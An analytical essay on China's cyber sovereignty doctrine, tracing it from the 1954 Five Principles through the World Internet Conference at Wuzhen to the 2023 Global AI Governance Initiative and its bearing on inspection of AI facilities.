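# China's cyber sovereignty doctrine and its positions on AI governance

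## What cyber sovereignty means

Cyber sovereignty is the doctrine that a state has supreme authority over networks, data, content and internet policy on its territory, and that other states must respect that authority. China is its leading advocate. President Xi Jinping took up the idea in public in 2014, at the first World Internet Conference, a yearly meeting that China hosts in Wuzhen. Chinese diplomats have since promoted it at the United Nations and written it into joint initiatives with Southeast Asian and African governments. The Chinese term, *wangluo zhuquan*, is also translated as "internet sovereignty", "network sovereignty" and "sovereignty in cyberspace".

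China's statements on artificial intelligence, including the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, now use much of the same language. Some proposals for AI safety agreements would have foreign inspectors visit data centres, read records or test models. China might refuse such inspections because it rejects outside interference in its networks, but how much it would have to refuse depends on what the doctrine claims.

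### The Five Principles and the UN Charter

The vocabulary of cyber sovereignty is older than the internet. In 1954 China and India wrote five principles into an agreement on trade and travel between India and Tibet: mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Chinese governments have since treated these Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence as a foundation of their foreign policy. Yang (2024), in *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty*, reports that Xi's later principles for the internet are believed to echo them deliberately.

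Non-interference, the third of the five, is the rule that no state may intervene in matters within another state's domestic authority. A related provision, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, bars the United Nations itself, rather than its members, from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. It makes an exception for enforcement measures by the Security Council, where China holds a veto. The duty that states owe one another rests on customary law and on the sovereign equality of members, which Article 2(1) lays down. Chinese statements about the internet usually cite sovereign equality.

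Neither source settles what counts as domestic. This was already hard to decide for trade and human rights, and it is harder for the internet, where a page stored in one country can be opened in another.

### From the 2010 white paper to the codes of conduct

In June 2010 the State Council Information Office, the information arm of China's cabinet, published the white paper *The Internet in China*. It states that the internet within Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty, which others should respect. Foreigners in China may go online but must obey Chinese law, and the paper lists what that law forbids anyone to spread: material that subverts state power, damages "state honor and interests", jeopardises ethnic unity, propagates "heretical or superstitious ideas" or spreads rumours, along with pornography, gambling and incitement to crime. The paper also states that national networks,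 "though connected", belong to different sovereignties. It calls for an internet administration body under the UN and equal rights in managing the network's fundamental resources.

Readers abroad disagreed about how new this was. The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars, remarked that it would be hard to find a government that disputed the sovereignty claim. Fayette (2010), in *China's White Paper on the Internet and Internet Sovereignty*, contrasted the claim with the 1996 manifesto in which the American writer John Perry Barlow told governments to leave cyberspace to its inhabitants, and judged the two ideas mutually exclusive. Both readings are fair. Barlow's view had a following among early internet users, but few governments ever held it, and in 2003 a UN summit on the information society had already declared that "policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues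 is the sovereign right of States".

That sentence reappeared almost word for word in September 2011 in a text that China wanted the whole UN to adopt. Li, Churkin and colleagues (2011), in *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China*, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, sent the Secretary-General a draft International Code of Conduct for Information Security. Yang places the proposal in the context of the Arab Spring, the uprisings of that year in which protesters organised partly online. The code was to be voluntary. States that joined would pledge, among other things,

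- to respect one another's sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence, and also human rights;
- to help curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment";
- to stop other states from using their core technologies or supply-chain advantages to undermine a country's independent control of its own information technology;
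- to respect the freedom to seek and share information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations";
- to promote a "multilateral, transparent and democratic" system for managing the internet.

The second and fourth pledges go well beyond the 2003 summit language. The second would commit a government to helping its neighbour suppress unwelcome content. The fourth would let national law set the limits of free expression, with no outside standard for judging that law.

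Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the sponsors, and the six governments submitted a revised code to the United Nations in the *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (2015). A United Nations group of government experts "noted" the proposal later that year, but the General Assembly has never adopted it. The United States had already objected. *China Uses UN Conference to Promote Its Vision of Cyberspace* (2014), a U.S. State Department cable about a workshop in Beijing, reports that the American delegate called the code fundamentally at odds with freedom and human rights.

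### Xi's four principles

Xi Jinping gave the best-known statement of the doctrine at the second Wuzhen conference in December 2015, where he named four principles for reforming how the world runs the internet (Xi 2015, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*).

The first is respect for cyber sovereignty. He said countries have the right to "independently choose their own path of cyber development ..." and internet policies, and to take part in international governance on an equal footing. He added that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony", interfere in other countries' internal affairs, or support cyber activities that undermine their national security. He did not name any country, but two years earlier Edward Snowden had exposed the US National Security Agency's global surveillance programmes. Yang notes that Chinese scholarship on internet sovereignty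 multiplied after those disclosures.

The second principle, maintenance of peace and security, covers cybercrime, terrorism and the risk of conflict online. It includes a warning against any state seeking "absolute security" for itself at the expense of others. The third, openness and cooperation, is a call to drop zero-sum thinking. Most governments could endorse either of these principles. The fourth, cultivation of good order, again concerns content. Xi described order as the guarantee of freedom and wanted everyone online to follow ethical standards and obey the law, which in China includes the long list of forbidden material.

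### The rights in the Sovereignty in Cyberspace papers

Chinese scholars have tried to define what the speech left open. The first attempt was *Network Sovereignty* (2019), which the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations wrote with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University, and which soon took the English title *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice*. American diplomats describe the institute as an affiliate of China's Ministry of State Security. Wuhan University's revisions, titled *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, followed in 2020, 2021 and 2024, and the number of sponsoring institutions had grown from three to eleven by the last of them. None of these papers is law or formal policy. Yang treats them as the government's latest effort to formulate its norms, which seems right given the sponsors and the Wuzhen platform. But she also cites research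 that found wide disagreement inside China over what the concept means and where a "network frontier" would run.

All the versions for which a full list of rights is to hand contain the same four.

**Independence** is the right to choose a path of development, a model of governance and internet policies "free from any external interference". The 2024 version cites Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, which bans acts such as distorting historical facts and offending religious belief online. On this view, other governments have no right to make Vietnam change the law.

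**Equality** is the right to join in writing international rules on the same footing as other countries. At the 2014 workshop in Beijing, Fu Cong, then the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, applied this principle to ICANN, the Californian non-profit that oversees the internet's domain names. He wanted more developing countries among its government advisers, and he wanted them to have a bigger say.

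**Jurisdiction** has three branches. A state may legislate, as China did with its Cybersecurity Law of 2016. It may administer, as Chinese regulators do when they license commercial websites and register non-commercial ones. Its courts may also try cases, including those involving the Chinese crimes of breaking into computers and supplying destructive programs.

**Cyber-defence**, which the 2019 paper called self-defence, is a country's right to protect its interests against outside infringement, within the limits of the UN Charter. The 2024 version gives two foreign examples: a 2019 Russian law meant to keep the Russian internet running when it cannot reach servers abroad, and Pakistan's policy of treating a cyber-attack on key information infrastructure as aggression against its sovereignty.

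Jurisdiction is the right that has expanded most. Under the 2019 version, a state harmed by online activity abroad could ask the foreign government for judicial assistance. By 2021 the drafters were claiming jurisdiction over activity abroad that has a "genuine and substantial connection" to the state. The 2024 version added universal jurisdiction, which ordinarily requires no such connection, but kept the connection requirement. It also devotes a passage to attacking "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying other countries' laws, chiefly American ones, in foreign territory. The drafters can reply that their own claim is conditional on self-restraint and reciprocity. But the governments they criticise would also claim a genuine connection to their cases, and the papers give no test for deciding who is right.

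The 2021 version also sets out obligations, whereas the 2019 paper had only rights and general principles. States must not interfere in one another's internal affairs online or knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber activity, and they must protect the lawful interests of people and companies under their jurisdiction. They also may not access another country's cyber infrastructure "without permission", which is the duty that matters most for later disputes about inspection. In 2024, Wuhan University and its partners applied a similar rule to data, asking states not to directly access the data of companies or individuals abroad without legal permission.

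### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "cyber sovereignty" covers a state's authority at home, its freedom from outside interference and its equal say in international rules. Speakers shift between these meanings, and someone who accepts the first is often assumed to accept all three.

Authority at home is a government's authority over the people, firms and machines on its territory. Almost every state exercises it. The European Union restricts the transfer of personal data outside its borders, and the Chinese drafters list this as an example of cyber sovereignty.

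Freedom from interference concerns what other states may do. It covers physical or digital intrusion and, in Chinese usage, also political pressure and hostile information. Western governments disagree about the law on intrusion. The Netherlands and Germany hold that sovereignty is a binding rule and that violating it by cyber means is unlawful, and France has said that a state's penetration of French systems may breach it. In 2018, the British Attorney General denied that international law contains a separate rule of this kind for cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention. Britain still retains authority over its own networks under this view, which shows that a state can accept authority at home without accepting China's reading of interference. China's legal position is close to that of several European states on intrusion alone, but diverges from theirs when the supposed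 interference is a news report or a criticism of censorship.

An equal say concerns who makes the rules. It underlies the 2024 version's complaint about a few countries forming "exclusive circles", meaning rule-making or technology-sharing bodies for chosen states. A government could have complete control at home and suffer no intrusion, yet still be excluded when other countries draft the standards.

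### Censorship and a divided network

The main objection to the doctrine is that it makes censorship sound legally respectable. China Media Project's *internet sovereignty* (2015) observes that under this principle China reserves the right to control information across its borders as well as within them, even where this infringes the information rights of people elsewhere. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* describes the doctrine as a "kit" of technology, regulation and ideology for export to authoritarian governments. It cites Chinese advice to Russian officials on censorship and surveillance, technical help for African governments, and state loans that finance sales of surveillance equipment. This evidence shows that China exports tools of control, but it is weaker on what the doctrine adds to those exports, since a government can buy cameras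 and filters without a theory of sovereignty.

Chinese officials do little to deny that the main purpose of cyber sovereignty is to control online content. Fu Cong told the 2014 workshop that China guards its sovereignty so closely because some countries use the free flow of information to spread lies about other governments. According to the American cable, he said China had no choice but to do so unless those countries abided by non-interference.

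The second part of the objection is that national rules for national segments will break one network into many. The drafters answer that sovereignty "does not mean sealing off the cyberspace or breaking it up", and they ask states to avoid fragmentation and keep their technical standards compatible. This reply is adequate for cables and protocols but does little for users, because a filter can leave two networks compatible while their users see different things.

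China's stronger reply is that international law already recognises what critics call a Chinese invention. In 2013 a UN group of experts from fifteen governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that state sovereignty and the norms that flow from it "apply to State conduct of ICT-related activities" (ICT is information and communications technology). The China Institute of Contemporary International Relations and its partners quote those words. The rest of the sentence in the UN report extends the point to states' jurisdiction over ICT infrastructure within their territory. The reply therefore succeeds on infrastructure, because claiming authority over it at home is not in itself a departure from international law.

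A state's authority over a server does not extend to censorship. The same experts agreed in 2013 that efforts to secure these technologies must go hand in hand with respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms. Authority over a server determines who may regulate it, but does not settle whether a particular regulation violates its users' rights. China's 2011 code settled that question by making the freedom to share information subject to national law. Its critics reject this step.

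### Who makes the rules

In practice, the claim to an equal say is argued through a long dispute over two ways of running the internet. Under multilateral governance, governments make the rules, usually through the United Nations, with one seat for each state. Multi-stakeholder governance also gives companies, engineers and civil society a share in making the rules, and ICANN is the standard example. *China's Internet Governance* (Zhang, 2018) recounts how other states complained of American control because of ICANN's links to the US Department of Commerce, until the department's contract ended in 2016. The Internet Governance Forum, which grew out of the UN summits of 2003 and 2005, brings together the same mix of participants for discussion but makes no binding decisions.

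China prefers the multilateral model but does not reject the multi-stakeholder model outright. In 2015 Xi called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", in which companies, technical communities, non-governmental institutions and individual citizens all have a role. Fu Cong had said a year earlier that China did not oppose the multi-stakeholder model but thought governments should play the primary part. The dispute is therefore about who decides when the participants disagree. China argues that a company or an engineering body answers to nobody in most of the countries its choices affect, whereas a government at least represents a people. An American industry representative at the Beijing workshop gave the usual answer, that governments alone cannot develop standards because they cannot keep up with innovation. A German official denied that a few Western countries dominated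 internet governance. Even if one accepts China's point about representation, giving each state one seat leaves Chinese internet users with no voice apart from their government's.

### When a commitment becomes intrusive

The claim to freedom from interference matters most for agreements that must be verified. Verification is any procedure that gives one party evidence that another is keeping an agreement, and it need not involve entering a site. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and anyone can read a safety policy that a government has promised to publish. A commitment is intrusive when it allows outsiders to check compliance by accessing a state's facilities, equipment, records or models. For example, a promise to limit the computing power used to train an AI system would be intrusive if foreign inspectors could enter the data centre to count the chips, or examine logs of the chips'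 activity.

The doctrine allows China to accept inspections by agreement, even though they reach infrastructure and data over which the state claims supreme authority, and inspectors may learn far more than whether it kept its promise. The *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* papers prohibit access "without permission", and a state that signs an inspection agreement has given permission. The right to choose one's own policies includes the right to sign such an agreement. The doctrine therefore gives China a ground for refusing inspectors it has not invited and a strong reason to prefer terms it helped write, but it does not make refusal a legal duty. A treaty that China had negotiated as an equal, and that opened every member's sites to inspection on the same conditions, could satisfy all three claims. A foreign regulator's demand to enter a Chinese data centre under the regulator's own national law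 would conflict with the second.

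## The World Internet Conference, 2014 to 2026

China addressed its early texts on cyber sovereignty, such as the 2011 code of conduct, to other governments. At the World Internet Conference it has also tried to win over the companies and engineers who run much of the network. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, organised the first conference in November 2014 in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. Creemers (2014), in *China's Internet Gambit*, called the event a coming-out party for the agency and its director, Lu Wei. The CAC had recently grown out of a department of the State Council Information Office, and Creemers ranked it with the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department.

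Lu explained sovereignty by comparing the Chinese internet to a house. In October 2014 he told journalists that he did not enter other people's houses to take down their websites, but he claimed the right to choose the guests in his own, according to the Straits Times (Chang, 2014).

### The draft declaration of 2014

The founders of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu and executives from Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook attended the first conference, according to CircleID's *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit* (2014). The organisers' slogan described a world "shared and governed by all", but they tightly controlled the proceedings. AFP's *Amnesty feels 'chill' from China Internet meeting* (2014) describes a notice telling some journalists to ask questions only in interactive sessions and not to "walk about at will".

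At 11 p.m. on 20 November, after the main programme had ended, the organisers slipped a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under guests' hotel room doors and asked for any changes by 8 a.m. Many guests had already checked out, according to the Irish technology news site Silicon Republic. Those who remained also found a note encouraging them to sign, according to The China Project's *Global internet leaders kiss the ring in Wuzhen* (2017).

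The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) reproduces all nine points of the draft. Few guests would have objected to several of them, such as the calls for more bandwidth in developing countries, easier online trade and better protection of children. The seventh was a call to spread "positive energy", a Chinese official term for uplifting and politically supportive content. The second point, on sovereignty, was a call for the international community to "respect each country's rights to the development, use and governance of the Internet". Under this point, countries would also "refrain from abusing resource and technological strengths" to violate one another's internet sovereignty, and would build an order of "equality and mutual benefit".

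That last phrase comes from the Five Principles of 1954, and the request about technological strengths resembles the pledge in the 2011 code not to exploit core technologies and supply chains. A guest who believed only that governments may regulate servers on their own soil would therefore have endorsed much more than that, including Beijing's complaint about American technological power.

The next morning, Izumi Aizu, a researcher at Tama University in Tokyo, sent the organisers a letter of objection, which Mueller (2014) forwarded to a mailing list in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*. Aizu thanked them for a conference he had enjoyed, but said he could not review a draft that arrived in the middle of the night with an 8 a.m. deadline. He thought the procedure contradicted the slogan. He also objected that the draft left out the multi-stakeholder approach, the Universal Declaration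 of Human Rights and the Tunis Agenda, which governments had agreed at the UN's 2005 summit on the information society.

The same morning, James Seng, who worked for the company 21Vianet, presented a statement from nearly forty internet specialists, including Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer then at Google, and three former chief executives of ICANN. They asked China's internet leaders to accept five principles, among them an unfragmented network, technical standards set by rough consensus among engineers, and multi-stakeholder governance. Their statement did not mention the draft declaration. In a message included in Mueller's email thread, Seng wrote that he had heard Lu Wei had read the statement, and that a member of the organisers' staff was pleased to receive it.

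The conference never adopted the declaration. Chang reports that the organisers dropped it after overseas guests revolted, and that Western media called the event a fiasco while Chinese media called it a "watershed". Kuek Yu-Chuang, a vice-president of ICANN, told her it was a milestone because China had shown that it wanted to join the global conversation. The overnight deadline makes it hard to tell how many guests objected to the sovereignty clause itself. Aizu's letter suggests that more time would not have satisfied everyone, since most of his complaints were about what the text lacked.

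### The Wuzhen Initiative of 2015

Chinese officials tried again to collect signatures in September 2015, when they sought written pledges from American technology companies, according to Amnesty International's *Tech companies must reject China's repressive internet rules* (2015). That December, the organisers of the second Wuzhen conference closed the event with the Wuzhen Initiative, a text issued in their own name without signatories. In DigiChina's translation, *Wuzhen Initiative* (2015), the organising committee "puts forward" the document after discussion in an expert advisory committee. The organisers counted more than 2,000 representatives from over 120 countries and regions at the conference, but the text does not claim that they agreed to it. Issuing the Initiative this way removed the risk of another public refusal, but also made it evidence only of the organisers' views.

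The organisers gave sovereignty less space than in the previous year's draft, reducing it from a numbered point of its own to the clause "respect national sovereignty in cyberspace" in the fourth of five points, on peace and security. They dropped the warning about technological strengths. They now cited the Tunis Agenda, called for respect for "humankind's basic online rights", and wanted companies, technical communities and civil organisations to play a greater role. These changes address several of Aizu's complaints, although the organisers may have had other reasons for them.

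They conceded less on who makes the decisions. The Initiative still called for a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system, and the other participants were to act "on the basis of their own functions and responsibilities", which lets governments keep the final say. Xi had also put cyber sovereignty first in his speech at the same conference. China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022) reports that the speech went out on YouTube, which China blocks, and that guests received special passes to bypass the national firewall.

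### An international organisation with its seat in Beijing

In July 2022 the conference became a permanent body based in Beijing, called the World Internet Conference International Organization. China Media Project lists its organs as a general meeting of members, a board of directors, a secretariat, a high-level advisory board and a professional committee. Chinese state media reported that more than 100 "institutions, organizations, companies, and individuals" from nearly 20 countries had joined.

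The organisation's members are mostly companies, institutes and individuals, which is odd for a body devoted to cyber sovereignty, since China prefers multilateral governance. The membership makes more sense given Xi's formula of a "multilateral approach with multi-party participation", under which companies and experts get a place to talk and governments make the binding rules elsewhere. The organisation cannot commit any state to anything, and a foreign company gives up little by joining.

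The organisation's independence from the Chinese government is uncertain. David Bandurski, who directs China Media Project, predicted in 2022 that the CAC would run the secretariat from inside the agency, which would make the organisation "a limb" of the Party's external propaganda. In *Xi Jinping alerta sobre "riesgos y desafíos" de la IA*, the Spanish news agency EFE named the CAC as organiser of the 2024 summit, so the CAC remained involved in the conference after the change of status. This fits Bandurski's prediction but does not confirm it, because an agency can organise a yearly event without staffing the secretariat.

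### Artificial intelligence joins the agenda

Neither the 2014 draft nor the 2015 Initiative mentions AI. Both call for developing cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things. By 2022, the official description of the new organisation's mission included responding to the trend towards digitalisation, networking and "intelligence".

AI was the main subject of the 2024 summit. Xi said by video that AI had increased people's ability to change the world but had also brought unpredictable risks. The programme had 24 sub-forums and, EFE reported, included the creation of a special committee on AI and an international cooperation programme for think tanks. Like its parent organisation, such a committee can study and recommend but has no power over governments.

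The theme of the 2026 summit was open source. The organisers added an "AI Wuzhen Dialogue" for technology executives, scientists and developers of open-source models, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). They also publish a collection of exemplary projects for a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", the conference's standing slogan. For the 2026 edition, they selected eleven of more than 360 submissions from over 80 countries and regions.

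### Li Qiang's speech of November 2026

Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, opened the 2026 summit on 3 November. Xi had given an address on AI governance in July, at a different conference in Shanghai. Much of Li's speech was about what AI might do to people. He spoke of fears that machines will control humans and asked how to keep technology under human control (Li 2026, *Keynote Speech by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council*, official translation). "Human agency must remain paramount," he said. He listed cyberattacks, data poisoning, deepfakes and the false outputs of AI models among the new dangers, and called for "more controllable technology innovation".

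Later in the speech, Li said China opposed overstretching the concept of national security and building a "digital iron curtain", but he named no country. Beijing usually complains of overstretching when it objects to restrictions on trade and technology, chiefly export controls. "Digital iron curtain" recalls Winston Churchill's 1946 phrase for the frontier between communist and non-communist Europe. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the foreign ministry, repeated the point about digital iron curtains the same day. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026) and the Russian state agency Sputnik, in *China Opposes Creation of Digital Iron Curtain* (2026), both reported the phrase.

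The word for sovereignty, *zhuquan*, does not occur in 李 (2026), *李强在2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式上的主旨演讲（全文）*, the complete Chinese text. The words for hegemony and for interference in internal affairs, both of which Xi used in 2015, are also absent. Most of the doctrine's content is still there, though. Li said that countries naturally differ in their ideas about governing cyberspace and in the paths they take, which is a mild form of the right to choose one's own policies. He asked for "true multilateralism", which is the claim to an equal say. His complaint about the iron curtain is close to the one in the 2014 draft, where the organisers described the misuse of technological strengths as a violation of sovereignty.

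There may be a practical reason for the new vocabulary. In 2014 China was mainly defending its right to keep out foreign content, whereas in 2026 Li was objecting to foreign governments that keep Chinese companies away from technology and markets. Sovereignty is an awkward basis for that objection, because a state that restricts what its own firms may sell abroad is also setting policy on its own territory. Appeals to openness and shared benefit suit the complaint better, but they are open to the objection that China itself blocks thousands of websites and Western apps, as EFE notes. Chinese officials could answer that filtering content at home differs from cutting other countries off from chips, which is true but matters little to the foreign companies China blocks.

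Li also promised that China would respect every country's "legitimate" concerns about cybersecurity. He offered no way to tell a legitimate concern from an overstretched one, which is the point Beijing and Washington dispute over export controls.

The speech took a firm tone on AI safety but gave little detail. Li said that the faster innovation goes, the tighter the reins of security must be, and he wanted practical cooperation to stop technology from slipping out of control. He proposed no limit on AI systems, no test and no exchange of information that another government could later check, and nothing in this part of the speech would require China to allow inspections.

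Li's support for open source bears more directly on outside scrutiny. He urged countries to encourage open source and joint research, and promised that China would share technology and knowledge. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who contrasted China's approach with the closed models that large American companies often prefer. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, foreign researchers can test it without entering a Chinese facility or asking for permission. This kind of scrutiny does not conflict with the doctrine. But it covers only the models that companies choose to release, and it reveals little about their data centres or training records. Publication also weakens control, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have copied. Li asked for both openness and control without discussing how to combine them.

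### Attendance and influence

The conference has always been well attended, though mostly by Chinese delegates. The Internet Governance Project's *Wuzhen promotes the Chinese internet way* (2016) put attendance that year at about 1,600, and the trade publication Mobile World Live reported 1,500 delegates in 2017, the vast majority of them from China. The 2016 article described the event as the Communist Party's invitation-only answer to the UN's Internet Governance Forum. GISWatch, a civil-society publication on internet policy, likewise calls it a state-run counterweight to that forum.

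Western business leaders attended in large numbers for only a few years. Fortune's *China's Xi spreads censorship ideals at Internet conference* (2015) reported that the guests included LinkedIn's chairman, Reid Hoffman, and executives from Alphabet and Apple. The high point was 2017, when Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google headlined the event and the head of Cisco also attended. A year later most of the large American companies stayed away, and Google sent a regional manager, who did not speak. *Grand internet vision is starting to ring hollow* (2018), a Bloomberg report in Macau Daily Times, adds that staff outnumbered delegates and media, and that the most prominent government figure there was a former prime minister of Pakistan. In 2024 EFE counted representatives of 53 countries and described the summit as more regional than before, with no guests as prominent as Cook and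 Pichai.

The low American turnout in 2018 is only weak evidence that the companies rejected cyber sovereignty. Lu Wei, who had courted Silicon Valley in person, was in prison by late 2018, awaiting trial for corruption. The United States and China had also begun a trade war, which Kitty Fok of the market research firm IDC China thought a more likely cause than censorship. American companies had in any case come to Wuzhen hoping to enter the Chinese market, so their presence in 2017 was equally weak evidence that they accepted the doctrine.

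Governments and international bodies still take part. The United Nations' *Opening Ceremony 2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit* (2025) is a video message to that year's guests. Yolanda Díaz, one of Spain's deputy prime ministers, spoke at the 2026 opening before about 1,800 people, according to 伍 and 商's Xinhua report, *李强出席2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (2026). *李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026), from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, highlights one company speaker, Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai. John Hoffman of GSMA Ltd, part of the mobile operators' trade association, attended for the eleventh time.

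The conference's influence on what other governments write is much harder to establish. Many states have tightened control of the internet, and Chang had already listed some in 2014: Singapore was licensing news websites, India was debating a national filter, and France was blocking antisemitic pages. But these governments acted before the first conference or within days of it, and for their own reasons. Shared wording is no better as evidence. Southeast Asian and African governments have joined China in initiatives that contain sovereignty language, but China had put the same language into the 2011 code, three years before the first conference. None of this shows a government copying a clause from the conference into its own law.

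Chinese diplomats have continued to make the argument in forums where governments do negotiate texts. Devex's *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* draws on internal documents from the closed-door talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on digital technology and AI. Ten years after the draft declaration, China was still trying to persuade the other delegations to give priority to national sovereignty and security.

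## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the texts that follow it

China's main statement of principles on artificial intelligence is the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), consists of a short preamble and eleven non-binding proposals. China still relies on the Initiative, and in November 2025 submitted it to a UN panel on science and technology as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

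Five days after the launch, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, sent the text to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) and asked the UN to circulate it under five General Assembly agenda items. In debates on two of these, information security and cybercrime, governments have long argued about sovereignty online. The others included sustainable development and biological weapons, so the list may only show how widely China wanted the text read. Xi was also still promoting the older doctrine. On 8 November he told the Wuzhen conference by video that his 2015 principles for the internet had won wide international recognition, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023). Comparing the initiative's wording with those principles better shows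 whether China carried them over to AI.

### The data initiative of 2020

The closest model for the AI initiative is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), also known as the Global Data Security Initiative, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed on 8 September 2020. Five weeks earlier, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had expanded the Clean Network, a programme to remove Chinese companies from American communications. Lawfare lists five new measures, which were meant to keep Chinese carriers off American networks and Chinese apps out of American app stores, stop Chinese phone makers from offering American apps, keep American data out of Chinese companies' clouds, and protect undersea cables. David Fidler, of the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the State Department's description of the programme as a defence against "malign actors, such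 as the Chinese Communist Party". The department claimed that more than thirty countries were taking part.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) puts Wang's launch remarks into English, connects the proposal with cyber sovereignty, and names three American targets. The first is surveillance of the kind Snowden exposed. The second is the claim to reach data abroad, as in the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that US providers store in other countries. The third is what Wang called "politicizing" data security, which covers the Clean Network.

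The data initiative sets out rules based on these complaints. It says states should respect one another's sovereignty, jurisdiction and governance of data, and should not obtain data held in another country from companies or individuals without that country's permission. Police who need such data should ask for judicial assistance. Companies should obey the law where they operate and not install backdoors (hidden means of access) in their products. Governments should keep the supply chain for information technology "open, secure and stable". Wang added that China had never required Chinese companies to break other countries' laws by handing over data held abroad, and never would.

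Chinese diplomats promoted the proposal mainly as an answer to the campaign against Chinese equipment. Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, told a conference on 5G mobile networks in November 2020 that the proposal would help keep political factors out of 5G. DigiChina found that these efforts slowed markedly in 2021.

Parts of the 2020 text reappear in the AI Initiative. In both, China calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and invites participants ranging from governments to individuals to act under the principles of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The sentence that introduces the proposals is also the same. These are stock phrases of Chinese diplomacy, so the overlap shows little more than that the same ministry wrote both documents. A comparison of the individual clauses is needed to tell whether the doctrine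 was also carried over.

### The clauses and their predecessors

The table compares the Initiative's clauses on relations between states, and its main safety clause, with the closest earlier text on the internet or data.

| The AI Initiative, 2023 | Closest earlier text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when supplying them with AI | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020: respect other states' sovereignty and jurisdiction over data; companies obey the law where they operate | The duty now covers AI products and services |
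| No use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in internal affairs | Xi, 2015: no interference in internal affairs and no cyber activity that harms another country's national security | China now names manipulation and disinformation |
| Equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size, strength or social system | Xi, 2015: an equal footing in international governance | Equality now extends to the technology as well as the rules |
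| Consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices" | Xi, 2015: a right to choose one's own path, regulation and policies | Milder: China asks for respect and does not claim a right |
| Discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI | The 2010 white paper: an internet administration body under the UN | Milder: China supports discussions and describes no body |
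| No ideological lines or exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI | Xi, 2015: no decisions by one party or by a few among themselves | The complaint moves from rule-making to access |
| No monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain | The 2011 code of conduct: no use of core technologies or supply chains against another country's control of its own | China now objects to sanctions and export controls |
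| Testing by risk level, human control, and AI that people can review, monitor and trace | None | New to this line of texts |

The Initiative largely carries over the cyber sovereignty doctrine. Seven of the table's eight rows have a recognisable precedent in it, and the match is closest for the duty to respect sovereignty and obey local law. The clause on equal rights opens with the principles of "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit", wording that goes back to the Five Principles of 1954.

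The claim to equality has changed more than the others. In 2015 Xi asked for an equal part in writing rules. A country could have that and still be unable to buy advanced chips. China now claims an equal right to "develop and use" AI, which lets it describe a refusal to sell chips as a breach of equality. This goes well beyond the sovereign equality in the UN Charter, which gives no state a claim to another's technology.

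The Initiative's remaining proposals have little to do with sovereignty. China wants AI to serve people's wellbeing and help with climate change, and asks governments, especially those of major countries, to be prudent about its military uses. It also calls for privacy, unbiased systems, ethical review and technical tools to help govern AI. Much of this comes from the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), issued eleven months earlier. The two documents share an almost identical sentence on clarifying the responsibilities of those who work with AI and answering ethical concerns "at home and abroad". The Initiative therefore draws on two series of texts, one on cyber sovereignty and one on AI ethics.

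### What the Chinese version adds

The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, differs from the official English in three places that matter for sovereignty.

The first difference is in the duty on suppliers. Under the Chinese text, those who provide AI to another country should respect its sovereignty, strictly obey its laws and "accept the jurisdiction of its laws" (*jieshou taguo falü guanxia*). The English version omits the last duty, as does the English text that Zhang Jun sent to the UN. Under the English wording, an American company serving users in Kenya from computers in the United States could follow Kenyan law but deny that a Kenyan court had any authority over it. Under the Chinese wording, it would have to answer to the court. A Chinese company with customers in Europe would likewise have to answer to European regulators. The omission may be deliberate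 or a translator's shortcut.

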